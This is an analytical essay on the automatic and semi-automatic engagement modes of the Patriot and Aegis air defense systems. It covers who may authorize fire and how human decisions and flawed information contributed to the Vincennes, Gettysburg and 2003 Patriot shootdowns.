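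Safeguard was meant to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone gave permission to begin, Hawley writes, "The computer fought the air battle." He thinks this was a reasonable choice for a weapon that would face the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly would have been at that altitude, and the consequences of letting a warhead through were so severe that commanders could tolerate a great deal of risk.

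The origin story rests on one conversation with an engineer Hawley does not name, and he cites no document. It is plausible, given his position, but it can hardly account for all of Patriot's software, because safe-passage corridors and credit for a friendly transponder reply would have been useless against warheads in space. The part borrowed from Safeguard was more likely the logic that chooses targets and times the launches. Hawley says Patriot got an automatic mode because one was available from Safeguard and because a mostly automated system might be useful in some possible Cold War situations, such as an attack by more missiles than people could handle.

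Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with airliners, helicopters and returning fighters. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Suppose damage has knocked out a friendly fighter's radio and transponder, and the pilot takes the shortest way home, outside the corridor. The software can detect the course and the silence, both of which make the fighter look hostile. A controller who has heard another pilot report the damage knows the fighter is friendly, but that report helps only if it reaches the battery and someone there has the time and skill to act on it.

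Early work by Hawley and his colleagues supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, though the Army's written guidance did not always reflect this. Besides the quality of the software, Hawley objects that the mode is "mostly an all-or-none" process with few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The crew can either let the whole automatic process run or leave automatic mode, with few options in between.

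The settings in the 1987 manual allow much more than a choice between turning automatic fire on and off. A crew could place a weapons-hold area around a refueling track for friendly aircraft and keep automatic fire everywhere else. It could limit automatic fire to hostile tracks by choosing weapons tight. It could also change the list of places to defend, move the preferred firing range, or lengthen the override time.

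Most of them, though, are settings for areas or whole classes of tracks, and crews enter many of them before the fighting starts. Hawley's complaint is about real-time control. Once the countdown for a track has started, the operator can let it run, fire early, put the track on hold or relabel it. The manual offers no way to have the system refer doubtful tracks to the operator and fire automatically only at clear ones, because by then the system has already converted the identification score into a label that doesn't show the doubt. Hawley is persuasive on that point. Aegis also acts on fixed conditions, but its captain can at least write a narrow rule and require a person to approve every shot under it.

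### What later software changed

The publicly known changes since 1987 mostly concern how Patriot detects and classifies objects. After the 1988 upgrade against ballistic missiles, the Army fielded another in 1990 and a third after the 1991 Gulf War. The Post Deployment Build 4 software, which Ash and colleagues prepared to test in 1996, was meant to improve the detection of ballistic missiles and the radar's performance at low altitude. It also added logic that used flight profile and other data to recognize anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Build 5 was to follow in 1999 with the PAC-3 missile and further work on classification and identification.

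These upgrades made the software's classifications more important, and the 1996 plan included measures of how often they were correct. But the planners put off another requirement, that the share of erroneous engagements not exceed a secret percentage, until the test of Build 5. The live flights also did a poor job of simulating airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The plan scheduled 188 appearances by hostile aircraft and only 28 by friendly ones, so a crew that called everything hostile would have been right 87 percent of the time.

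Much less is public about the mode switch. The manual from about 2000 describes the computer's launch command but not the two modes. It is not known whether crews can still set an override time of up to 30 seconds, or whether the same override time ever applied to both ballistic missiles and aircraft. In 2017 Hawley, who was still working for the Army, described the automatic mode in the present tense as mostly all-or-none.

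## When are crews supposed to switch to automatic?

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley, whose early studies had supported the same conclusion, recalls this guidance but doesn't name the document. Some people in the Army had wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The guidance concerned aircraft, because Patriot could not yet intercept ballistic missiles. The Army's later advice on ballistic missiles was very different.

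### Patriot: automatic against ballistic missiles

In 1997 the U.S. Army told its Patriot battalions to "fight in the automatic TBM [tactical ballistic missile] engagement mode". It explained that the system was designed to fight that way, and that once the software has classified a target as a ballistic missile, the operator has few decisions left and very little time to make them.

The manual's advice on planning a defense against aircraft contains no such instruction, and the Army was generally much more cautious about aircraft than about missiles. It wanted the rules of engagement for enemy aircraft, which set out when a unit may fire, to be clearly defined and widely distributed. It called the rules for missiles "less critical". A battalion assigned purely to missile defense was to engage aircraft only when higher authority directed it to and doing so did not interfere with shooting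 down missiles.

Much of the difference comes from how easily each target can be identified. A ballistic missile has a distinctive flight path, so commanders can base the rules on its trajectory and generally treat it as hostile (U.S. Army, 2020). Aircraft are harder to identify because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type. Commanders may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in position for one, or does not give the right friendly code.

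The 2020 manual's chapter on command and control explains who may authorize fire, but not when a crew should choose automatic. It mentions automatic mode only when defining an order that blocks it. The clearest public instruction therefore seems to be the one from 1997, which predates the restrictions the Army introduced after Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Aegis: automatic against a saturation attack

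There seems to be no public Navy order on when Aegis crews should use Auto-Special. The best evidence is still Captain Galluch's account, in which ships have no active weapons doctrine during routine sailing and crews use automatic fire only against a raid too large for the watch team to handle.

The Army's 1997 instruction depends on the type of target, because even a single ballistic missile leaves little time, while Galluch's rule depends more on the number of targets. His account is good evidence of what the Navy taught its captains, but it does not give a number of missiles at which a captain should switch to automatic, and another captain might reasonably switch at a different point.

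### Who may permit a shot

The engagement mode determines whether a person or the software starts a launch. Either way, the launch requires engagement authority, which for Patriot usually originates at a command level well above the battery.

According to a 2020 U.S. Army description, the joint force commander leads all the services' forces in an operation, approves the rules of engagement and appoints an area air defense commander, usually the officer in charge of the air forces. The area air defense commander can delegate engagement authority to regional and sector commanders, and further down to a battalion or battery. Army officers still command the Patriot units, but the area air defense commander controls their fire. An Army fire control officer works alongside whoever holds engagement authority, coordinates the batteries' engagements and helps protect friendly aircraft.

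The area air defense commander or a delegated subordinate also sets the weapons control status. Under weapons tight, the normal status, crews may fire only at hostile targets. Under weapons free they may also fire at unknown targets, and under weapons hold they may fire only in self-defense or when ordered by a proper higher authority. The status can differ by weapon system, part of the airspace and type of aircraft.

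A separate choice, the mode of control, determines whether a unit has to ask first:

- In centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. This reduces the risk to friendly aircraft.
- In decentralized control, the unit engages under the standing rules while headquarters watches and steps in by exception. This makes it more likely that a hostile aircraft will come under fire as soon as it is in range.
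- In autonomous operations, the unit has lost all communication with higher headquarters, and its commander takes full responsibility for following the existing rules.

"Autonomous" here means that a unit is cut off, not that its computer fires by itself. An autonomous battery can be in semi-automatic mode, with an operator ordering every shot.

Different levels of command can also hold the authority to engage ballistic missiles, drones, airplanes and helicopters. A battery might be free to engage missiles while a distant headquarters decides on every aircraft. According to the Army, Patriot crews typically need an order by voice or data link to engage aircraft.

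The U.S. Army wants commanders to delegate engagement authority to the lowest level possible, but this conflicts with its aim of preventing fratricide. In 1997 the Army warned that the danger to friendly aircraft is much greater in defensive operations, especially if the enemy has hit friendly command posts. A battery is also most likely to be cut off then and have to rely on rules agreed in advance. Its crew may have the least information about who is in the air when they are under the heaviest attack and have the strongest reason to use automatic.

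None of these restrictions removes the right of self-defense. Commanders at every level must do whatever is necessary to protect their forces and equipment from attack. The 1997 manual advised each battery to keep at least four PAC-2 missiles for its own defense in case ballistic missiles came in more than one wave. Under weapons hold, however, the crew would have to defend itself manually rather than with automatic fire.

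The Navy had to work out who should have the authority to fire at ballistic missiles. North Korea launched seven of them over the July 4 weekend in 2009. According to *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (Williams, 2011), the United States had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for its own territory, but not against tactical missiles aimed elsewhere. In February 2010, the Navy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it favored central planning and decentralized execution, because a ship might have only seconds to engage.

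Vice Admiral Williams, who was arguing for upgrades to naval missile defense, wrote that the captain might need to hold the authority to engage, with senior commanders stepping in only to stop an engagement. But Williams added that strategic considerations could keep that authority at the highest level. A ship that must ask permission needs a working connection to the person who can give it, and Williams considered the Navy's dependence on existing networks the essential problem. The guidance was still changing in 2011.

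If the captain holds the authority and has an Auto-Special rule active, the ship could fire at a target that neither the captain nor a senior commander has approved. A Patriot battery can do the same when its crew and controllers both work by exception. Whether crews write Auto-Special rules for ballistic missiles is not public.

### Automatic mode without permission to fire

Authority and engagement mode are separate, so a battery can be in automatic while its crew has no right to shoot. Suppose a Patriot battery is in automatic mode under weapons tight and decentralized control, so it may engage hostile aircraft without asking. The crew then hears by voice message that the regional commander is taking back the authority to engage aircraft and will decide each case.

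The crew now needs permission to fire on each aircraft, but the order does not change the computer's settings. Under the 1987 rules, a track labeled hostile would still be eligible for automatic fire. To obey the order, the crew has to switch to semi-automatic, place the airspace under weapons hold, or block individual tracks. Until it does, the system could fire without permission.

| | Crew has authority to fire | Crew lacks authority to fire |
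|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator may order the shot | The operator must wait for permission; the system does not fire |
| Automatic | The system fires at eligible tracks unless someone stops it | The system may still fire unless a setting or order blocks it |

The U.S. Army's "engage hold" order, which applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, the Army's longer-range missile defense system, prevents a system in automatic mode from engaging one specified target but lets missiles already in flight continue. Its main purpose is to prevent a second engagement of a target while the first is still under way. The order appears in the 2020 manual, which indicates that automatic mode was still in use or at least available then, though not how often crews selected it.

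An order for each track works only if someone notices the track in time. Weapons hold covers a whole area, but it stops automatic fire at everything there unless the commander can limit it to aircraft. Keeping the launchers on standby, as commanders did in 2003, has the weakness that led to the loss of the F-18.

### Four missiles in 60 seconds

An example with assumed numbers shows why commanders might accept these risks. Four missiles are approaching, and the crew, which handles one at a time, must launch against all of them within 60 seconds.

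If each engagement takes 50 seconds, the launches come at 50, 100, 150 and 200 seconds, and only the first is in time. With more help from the computer, each engagement might take 20 seconds, so the launches come at 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, and the last missile still gets through. To stop all four missiles, the crew would have to finish each engagement in 15 seconds. The assumed times roughly match the manual and Semi-Auto runs at Dahlgren, each of which had only one target.

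A real crew would divide the work. It could form two teams, or work like an assembly line, with one person starting on the second missile while another finishes the first. On an assembly line, the slowest step sets the pace:

*time of last launch = time for one complete engagement + (number of missiles − 1) × time for the slowest step*

If the slowest step takes 10 seconds, the results are:

| How the crew works | Last launch at 50 seconds per engagement | Last launch at 20 seconds per engagement |
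|---|---|---|
| One missile at a time | 200 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Two teams, two missiles each | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Assembly line | 80 seconds | 50 seconds |
| All four at once | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |

Parallel work can therefore make automatic fire unnecessary in a raid of this size, but some steps may be impossible to share. If one officer must approve every shot and takes 20 seconds over each, the four approvals alone take 80 seconds, however many people prepare the engagements. A Patriot crew also has only two operators at the consoles, and in the 1987 arrangement one of them was supposed to protect friendly aircraft.

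In automatic mode, the system fires without waiting for approval, although the radar and launchers still limit how fast it can fire. An officer who wants to check all four tracks before the deadline still has an average of 15 seconds for each. If the officer does not reach a track in time, the system fires at it unchecked, whereas in semi-automatic mode the missile would get through.

### A simulation of automated decisions

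In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student team at the Naval Postgraduate School (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) tried to estimate how much automation a defense needs as the available time shrinks. They divided an engagement into 17 decisions, from collecting sensor data to authorizing a second attack, and gave each a level of automation from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything. They studied a proposed decision aid, not the existing modes of Aegis or Patriot.

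They used published figures for weapons and radars to calculate how long a defender would have, and then ran each case 1,000 times with small random variations:

| Threat and radar | Time available | Automation | Successful defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese WZ-8 drone, early warning radar | 58.65 minutes | People make all 17 decisions | 1,000 |
| Chinese DF-21D missile, early warning radar | 9.72 minutes | Mixed, with less automation for riskier decisions | 0 |
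| The same missile and radar | 9.72 minutes | Mixed, with more automation for six decisions | 1,000 |
| Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile, Aegis radar | 1.51 minutes | The computer makes all 17 decisions | 835 |

For the first of two runs against the DF-21D, the team set the level of automation for each decision by how harmful a mistake would be. It left checking how close friendly forces were and choosing how to attack mostly to people, because it considered those decisions the riskiest. With those settings, the missile always arrived before the defenders had finished choosing an attack. To win, the team had to automate six decisions further, including the two it considered riskiest.

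The success rates are weak evidence of how real crews would perform because the team did not measure how long people take. It divided the 58.65 minutes available against the drone by 17 and allowed a person 3.45 minutes for each decision. The crew at Dahlgren completed an entire manual engagement in well under a minute. Its target was easy, but the time still suggests that the simulated people were far too slow.

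The automated times came from the same kind of division. Dividing 1.51 minutes by 17 gives about 5.3 seconds per decision, 97 percent less than 3.45 minutes. When Jones and colleagues varied their assumptions, they found that success against the fastest missile required a time saving of more than about 97 percent. This result is largely the same arithmetic, so it is not independent evidence that only a computer could decide fast enough.

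Other assumptions made the defense look better than it would be. In the simulations, every radar detected its target, every interceptor hit, and every threat flew straight at a constant speed. The drone case also assumed that a ground radar could detect an aircraft more than 4,800 kilometers away, which the curvature of the Earth would prevent. Most importantly, each run had only one threat. The team recommended that future work simulate several at once, the situation for which Galluch kept his saturation packages ready.

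### The 1987 law

Congress did once require a human decision for a different kind of missile defense system, the Strategic Defense Initiative. This was the Reagan administration's plan in the 1980s to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. Some of the proposed weapons would have had to fire within minutes of a Soviet launch, so a computer might have opened fire before anyone in authority could respond.

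The defense authorization act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989, passed in December 1987, barred federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting command and control systems for strategic defense that could fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the boost phase the missile's engines are still burning, and in the post-boost phase it is releasing its warheads.

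Patriot falls outside that description because it intercepts ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. The law also restricts what agencies may develop rather than how crews operate existing systems, and Patriot had already been in service with an automatic mode for almost four years when the law passed. Aegis ships come somewhat closer to the law's subject when they use the SM-3 to intercept missiles above the atmosphere, but these intercepts normally happen in midcourse, after the post-boost phase.

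Even if the law did cover Patriot, it would leave the main question open, because Congress did not specify whether an affirmative decision must concern each missile or could cover a whole attack. An operator who presses ENGAGE in semi-automatic mode would clearly satisfy the wording. But a commander who orders a battery into automatic because missiles are on the way has also made a human decision, as did whoever gave Safeguard permission to begin.

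## How have Aegis crews used these settings, and why were friendly and civilian aircraft still hit?

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The captain decided to fire, contrary to the common claim that the ship fired by itself. His was the kind of decision that Congress had called an "affirmative human decision" in a law seven months earlier. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, and the public evidence again points to a captain's order. In the year before that, destroyers in the same waters had been fighting off missiles and drones, sometimes with only seconds to respond. Far more is public about the people and the tracks in these cases than about the settings.

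### USS Vincennes, July 1988

The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Analysts used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the tracks second by second, along with the buttons that operators pressed at the command and decision consoles. The tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own displays.

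Captain Will Rogers was giving most of his attention to Iranian gunboats, which Vincennes had opened fire on at 10:13 local time. One of the ship's two main guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iraq had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake a year earlier, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend.

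Flight 655 took off at 10:17, about 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. It climbed normally inside a civilian air corridor, and its transponder transmitted code 6760 throughout in Mode 3, the IFF mode that civilian aircraft use. Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles away.

The first serious error concerned IFF. When the identification supervisor selected and queried the track, a separate indicator at the console displayed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode 2. The indicator picked up replies from only one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand to follow the selected track. The operator left the area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that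 day carried signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The main computer, which matches each reply to a track, held only the civilian code.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor reported that no flight was listed. *The Fog of War* attributes this answer partly to the darkness in the combat information center, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. Another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens, so the crew's guess now appeared alongside the radar data.

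At 10:21 Vincennes told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but wanted warnings first. The ship broadcast them on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty later judged the wording ambiguous because a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship was addressing. At about this time an officer told Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He did not fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles.

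During the next two minutes the crew's picture of the aircraft moved further and further from the data in the ship's own computers:

| | What the computers recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
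| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Mostly between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |
| Speed in the last minute | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots |

The petty officer who coordinated track information called out a falling altitude whenever the voice circuit was free, although his console would have shown a steady climb. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty's team thought he might have swapped the figures for range and altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Some of the recollections may also have formed afterward. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at six miles, which was the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

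Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the frigate USS Sides reported it over the data link as 4131, and Vincennes changed to that number. A British destroyer, HMS Manchester, later used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. Anyone who did so thinking it was still the airliner would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the crew's reports, though that may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old number.

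### Did Vincennes fire by itself?

The button presses make this very unlikely. In the last minute and a half, the anti-air warfare coordinator repeatedly pressed buttons to assign a weapon and engage, and the console displayed SELECT WEAPON. Another operator kept requesting a radar to illuminate the target, but the coordinator had not completed the authorization. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The missile system supervisor then asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud. The first missile left the launcher at 10:24:22, 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key, and another followed one second later.

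The Vincennes crew selected a weapon and confirmed an order, which should not have been necessary under an Auto-Special rule. This strongly suggests that people fired the missiles step by step. Rogers's standing orders also reserved weapons release for himself and the tactical action officer. The turning of the key would prove little by itself, because at Dahlgren the missiles also launched after an officer turned the key with Auto-Special active.

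The exact setting is still unknown. The Department of Defense lists the doctrine statements in force that day for IFF queries, identification, alerts and dropped tracks, but the first entry, which may have covered weapons, is missing from the released text. The console required a weapon selection, which suggests a setting near the manual end of the range, though the 1988 software may not have had the four settings that Scharre saw decades later.

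Vincennes had two Phalanx guns, a last defense against missiles that get close to the ship. One was out of order, and the other was in an automatic mode, "AAW AUTO", with "hold fire" on. That gun had nothing to do with the shootdown, which happened about eight miles from the ship.

Suspicion first fell on Aegis. Time reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would discredit the system, until leaked findings blamed the crew. Time also reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed bad information to Rogers, who ordered the launch.

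Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the command and decision system, but this does not necessarily support more automation. A computer with correct altitude data could still have fired at the airliner if its rule did not depend on altitude. Ships in the Gulf had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." If the captain had written an Auto-Special rule against any such track that came within 20 miles, it would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did, without waiting at 20 miles to see what the aircraft did next.

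The rules in force played a small part. One would have labeled a track "assumed enemy" if it was flying at 1,150 knots or more and above 55,000 feet, which excluded any airliner of this type. Another was supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Fogarty found that no target set off the alerts during the engagement, even though the airliner flew through that range. The rule may have had further conditions.

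Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had not answered the warnings, and had come from a military airfield during a battle. Crist's view seems more convincing, because Rogers already knew most of those things at 20 miles, when he chose to wait. After that, the aircraft came closer and was reported to be diving, though the shorter distance alone might have been enough to change his decision.

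Both men defended Rogers, as did Fogarty, who found no negligence. Rogers first heard of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and Crist put the real decision window at under a minute. Crist also pointed out that Rogers had moved his best air defense officer to a seat beside him, where that officer also handled reports to headquarters. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the job, was left mostly operating a console. This removed a second check on what the sailors reported. The officer beside Rogers could have seen on his display that the aircraft was climbing, but he told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the sailors.

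USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Crew members there recalled a civilian IFF code and a climb to around 11,000 feet. One had taken it for a regular Iranian passenger flight, and another remembered people yelling about a commercial aircraft. An officer on Sides judged it no threat to that ship and turned his attention elsewhere. Although these are recollections from after the event, and the aircraft was not heading for Sides, they make it hard to blame the radar. The timeline contains no message from Sides telling Vincennes that the aircraft might be civilian.

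Crowe defended Aegis too, pointing out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. But he thought the displays needed improvement. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to look at a small readout on a console. He recommended that the Navy look into marking tracks as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, where a captain busy with gunboats might have noticed the label.

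### Carney and the Red Sea

Aegis crews began their longest test of air defense in combat in October 2023, when Houthi forces in Yemen started launching drones and missiles over the Red Sea. According to *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024), a Navy account of one destroyer's deployment, the fighting began for most of the crew on October 19, when sailors in their quarters heard an order to clear the decks and then missiles leaving the ship. Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours. By the end of the deployment, it had fought 51 engagements.

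Nineteen targets in ten hours is an average of one every 32 minutes, a pace a watch team could have handled by hand if the targets had arrived evenly. They may well have come in groups, but the day's total does not show that Carney faced the kind of saturation attack for which Galluch reserved Auto-Special.

Ballistic missiles left much less time. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reports the captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, as saying that the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck, where a launch could hurt them. "Honestly from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," Robertson said. The figure applies to anti-ship ballistic missiles, not to every decision on the ship.

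Robertson's figure of nine seconds helps narrow down the possible settings. If it covered everything from detection to launch, a crew working manually at the pace of the Dahlgren demonstration would probably have been too slow. Semi-Auto or Auto SM might have been fast enough, and Auto-Special certainly would have been. The need to check for people on deck is a reason to keep a person in the sequence, although a captain could instead order everyone inside before activating an automatic rule.

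Robertson also said that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the systems that make sure "the ship is protecting itself." That phrase could refer to automatic fire or only to a good radar. He declined to give details about the weapons Carney had used, except to say that some targets were predictable enough for the ship's five-inch gun.

The officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz for his January 2025 article described how crews identify and shoot down targets, but did not discuss automatic settings. A serving officer said that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognize by its origin and speed, and that the crew can simply shoot it down. Drones are harder because they "just act like airplanes." For a doubtful track, the tactical action officer does a "hook and look," which means selecting the track, checking its data, and querying it again. The former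 destroyer commander called this hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

That contrast would be a reason to let the computer do more on its own against ballistic missiles than against drones, but the interviews do not make clear whether any captain in the Red Sea did so. Only the ships' records would show which rules were active, what conditions they contained, and how many of Carney's 51 engagements began without a separate human order. The interviews also predate the 2026 war with Iran, so they cannot show how crews set their systems then.

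The former commander also warned that ships' systems regularly go down and that sailors who train together often move to new posts before the ship deploys. He said crews get so used to deleting false radar tracks that they could delete a real missile. He thought luck had played a part in the Navy's record up to then. Gettysburg had shot down one of the Navy's own jets by the time the article appeared.

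### Gettysburg: two missiles in about a minute

Gettysburg was the air defense commander for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. The Navy released its investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of it.

The cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refueling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the first strikes on Yemen. Members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

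The ship's IFF and Link 16, which should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly, were also failing. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their own positions and identities, had been dropping out for days, and Marine Corps Times reports that it was down for about three hours on the evening of the strikes. The IFF faults came and went. Sometimes the display held old replies, sometimes it did not show Mode 5, the newer encrypted military mode, and sometimes the replies did not match tracks from the network that ships use to share radar data.

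The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. This matters more than the fault itself, because a crew that thinks IFF is working may take a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft is not friendly, instead of disregarding it and looking for other evidence.

The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. Later, as the jets were returning to the carrier, the watch in the combat information center was changing over. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the radar's coverage. The E-2D, a radar plane that was supposed to help watch the area, was also having trouble with its radar.

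Gettysburg's team believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two approaching F/A-18s appeared on its screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew got both the identification and the classification wrong, and the second error was especially dangerous because a crew has much less reason to hesitate over a cruise missile than over an aircraft.

The cruiser fired the first missile at about 11:25 p.m. Zulu time on December 21, which was already December 22 in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, thought the missile was meant for a drone until the missile turned toward them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered them both. About a minute after the first launch, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile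 passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

Marine Corps Times reports that at 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed blue symbols, meaning friendly, on a track that others had labeled an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the strike group staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. An order at 11:25 would have come too late for the first jet, but it might have prevented the second launch.

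The friendly symbols show that the correct identification was available somewhere in the strike group. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

### Was an automatic rule active on Gettysburg?

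An automatic rule was probably not involved, but the public evidence does not settle this. None of the published accounts mentions one. They describe a captain's "decision to engage", which most naturally means an order to fire at particular tracks. But activating an Auto-Special rule is also a decision, and an investigator could describe it in similar words.

The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft and did not fire at it. This weakly suggests that someone was choosing targets one by one, but the third aircraft might not have met the conditions of a rule, or somebody might have turned the firing key back in time. The Gettysburg investigation was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and settings are the kind of detail the Navy would remove.

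The investigators faulted the battle watch captain because he "did not negate an engagement", which implies that the cruiser could fire unless someone above it objected. So even if Hodges was in the loop for each shot, the staff on the carrier was on the loop, and it had about a minute between the first missile and the second to notice the mistake.

The investigation found Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. It also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options, and that his team could not help him regain a clear view of the situation. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025 and has not disclosed what other disciplinary action it took.

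The equipment's share of the blame is less clear than some accounts suggest. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, too little "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but that is hard to accept. The same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown, and the investigation included the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the captain's error.

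The Navy's response also points to the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. But the faults do not entirely excuse the crew, because the investigators concluded that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the watch team. Sailors on board had seen IFF fail repeatedly, but that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it that night.

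### What an order to fire rests on

In both shootdowns, the available evidence indicates that a person ordered the shot, and that person had inaccurate information about the target. The causes were nearly opposite. The Vincennes computer held the correct altitude and IFF code, but the crew reported something different to the captain. On Gettysburg, the system failed to show that the jets were friendly, and the crew relied on it too much.

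Believing the computer might have saved Flight 655, but it is roughly what went wrong on Gettysburg, so it is difficult to draw a simple lesson about trust. A crew would need to know which parts of the picture are reliable at that moment, which is much harder than following a general rule.

Requiring a human order helps when the person has information that the software lacks. The Gettysburg incident closely resembled the invented example of the friendly fighter with a failed transponder, except that the fault was on the ship. A person was in a position to save the jets, but the crew thought the fighters had already landed. The crew would have seen the same wrong tracks in Semi-Auto, Auto SM or manual control.

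Automatic fire would not have corrected the misidentifications either. A rule for incoming cruise missiles might have spared the jets if it relied on speed and altitude, or destroyed them if it relied on the crew's classification. On Vincennes, the human decision at least left time to catch the error. Rogers waited as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 10, and in that time someone could have read its altitude off a console and told him that it was climbing.

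## How did Patriot come to be run in automatic, and what went wrong in 2003?

Patriot crews first fought in automatic during the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Between those two incidents, a US Air Force pilot fired on a Patriot radar. According to the official reports, the crew decided to fire at the Tornado, but the missiles that hit the F/A-18 launched after an officer gave an order that, by one account, was not meant as an order to fire.

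### Scuds and the first automatic engagements

The Army's original guidance against automatic mode applied to aircraft, not to ballistic missiles such as the Scud. Ballistic missiles left crews little time to work manually. Hawley writes that a "brave new era of lethal autonomy" began when operators switched to automatic and engaged the first Scud of the war.

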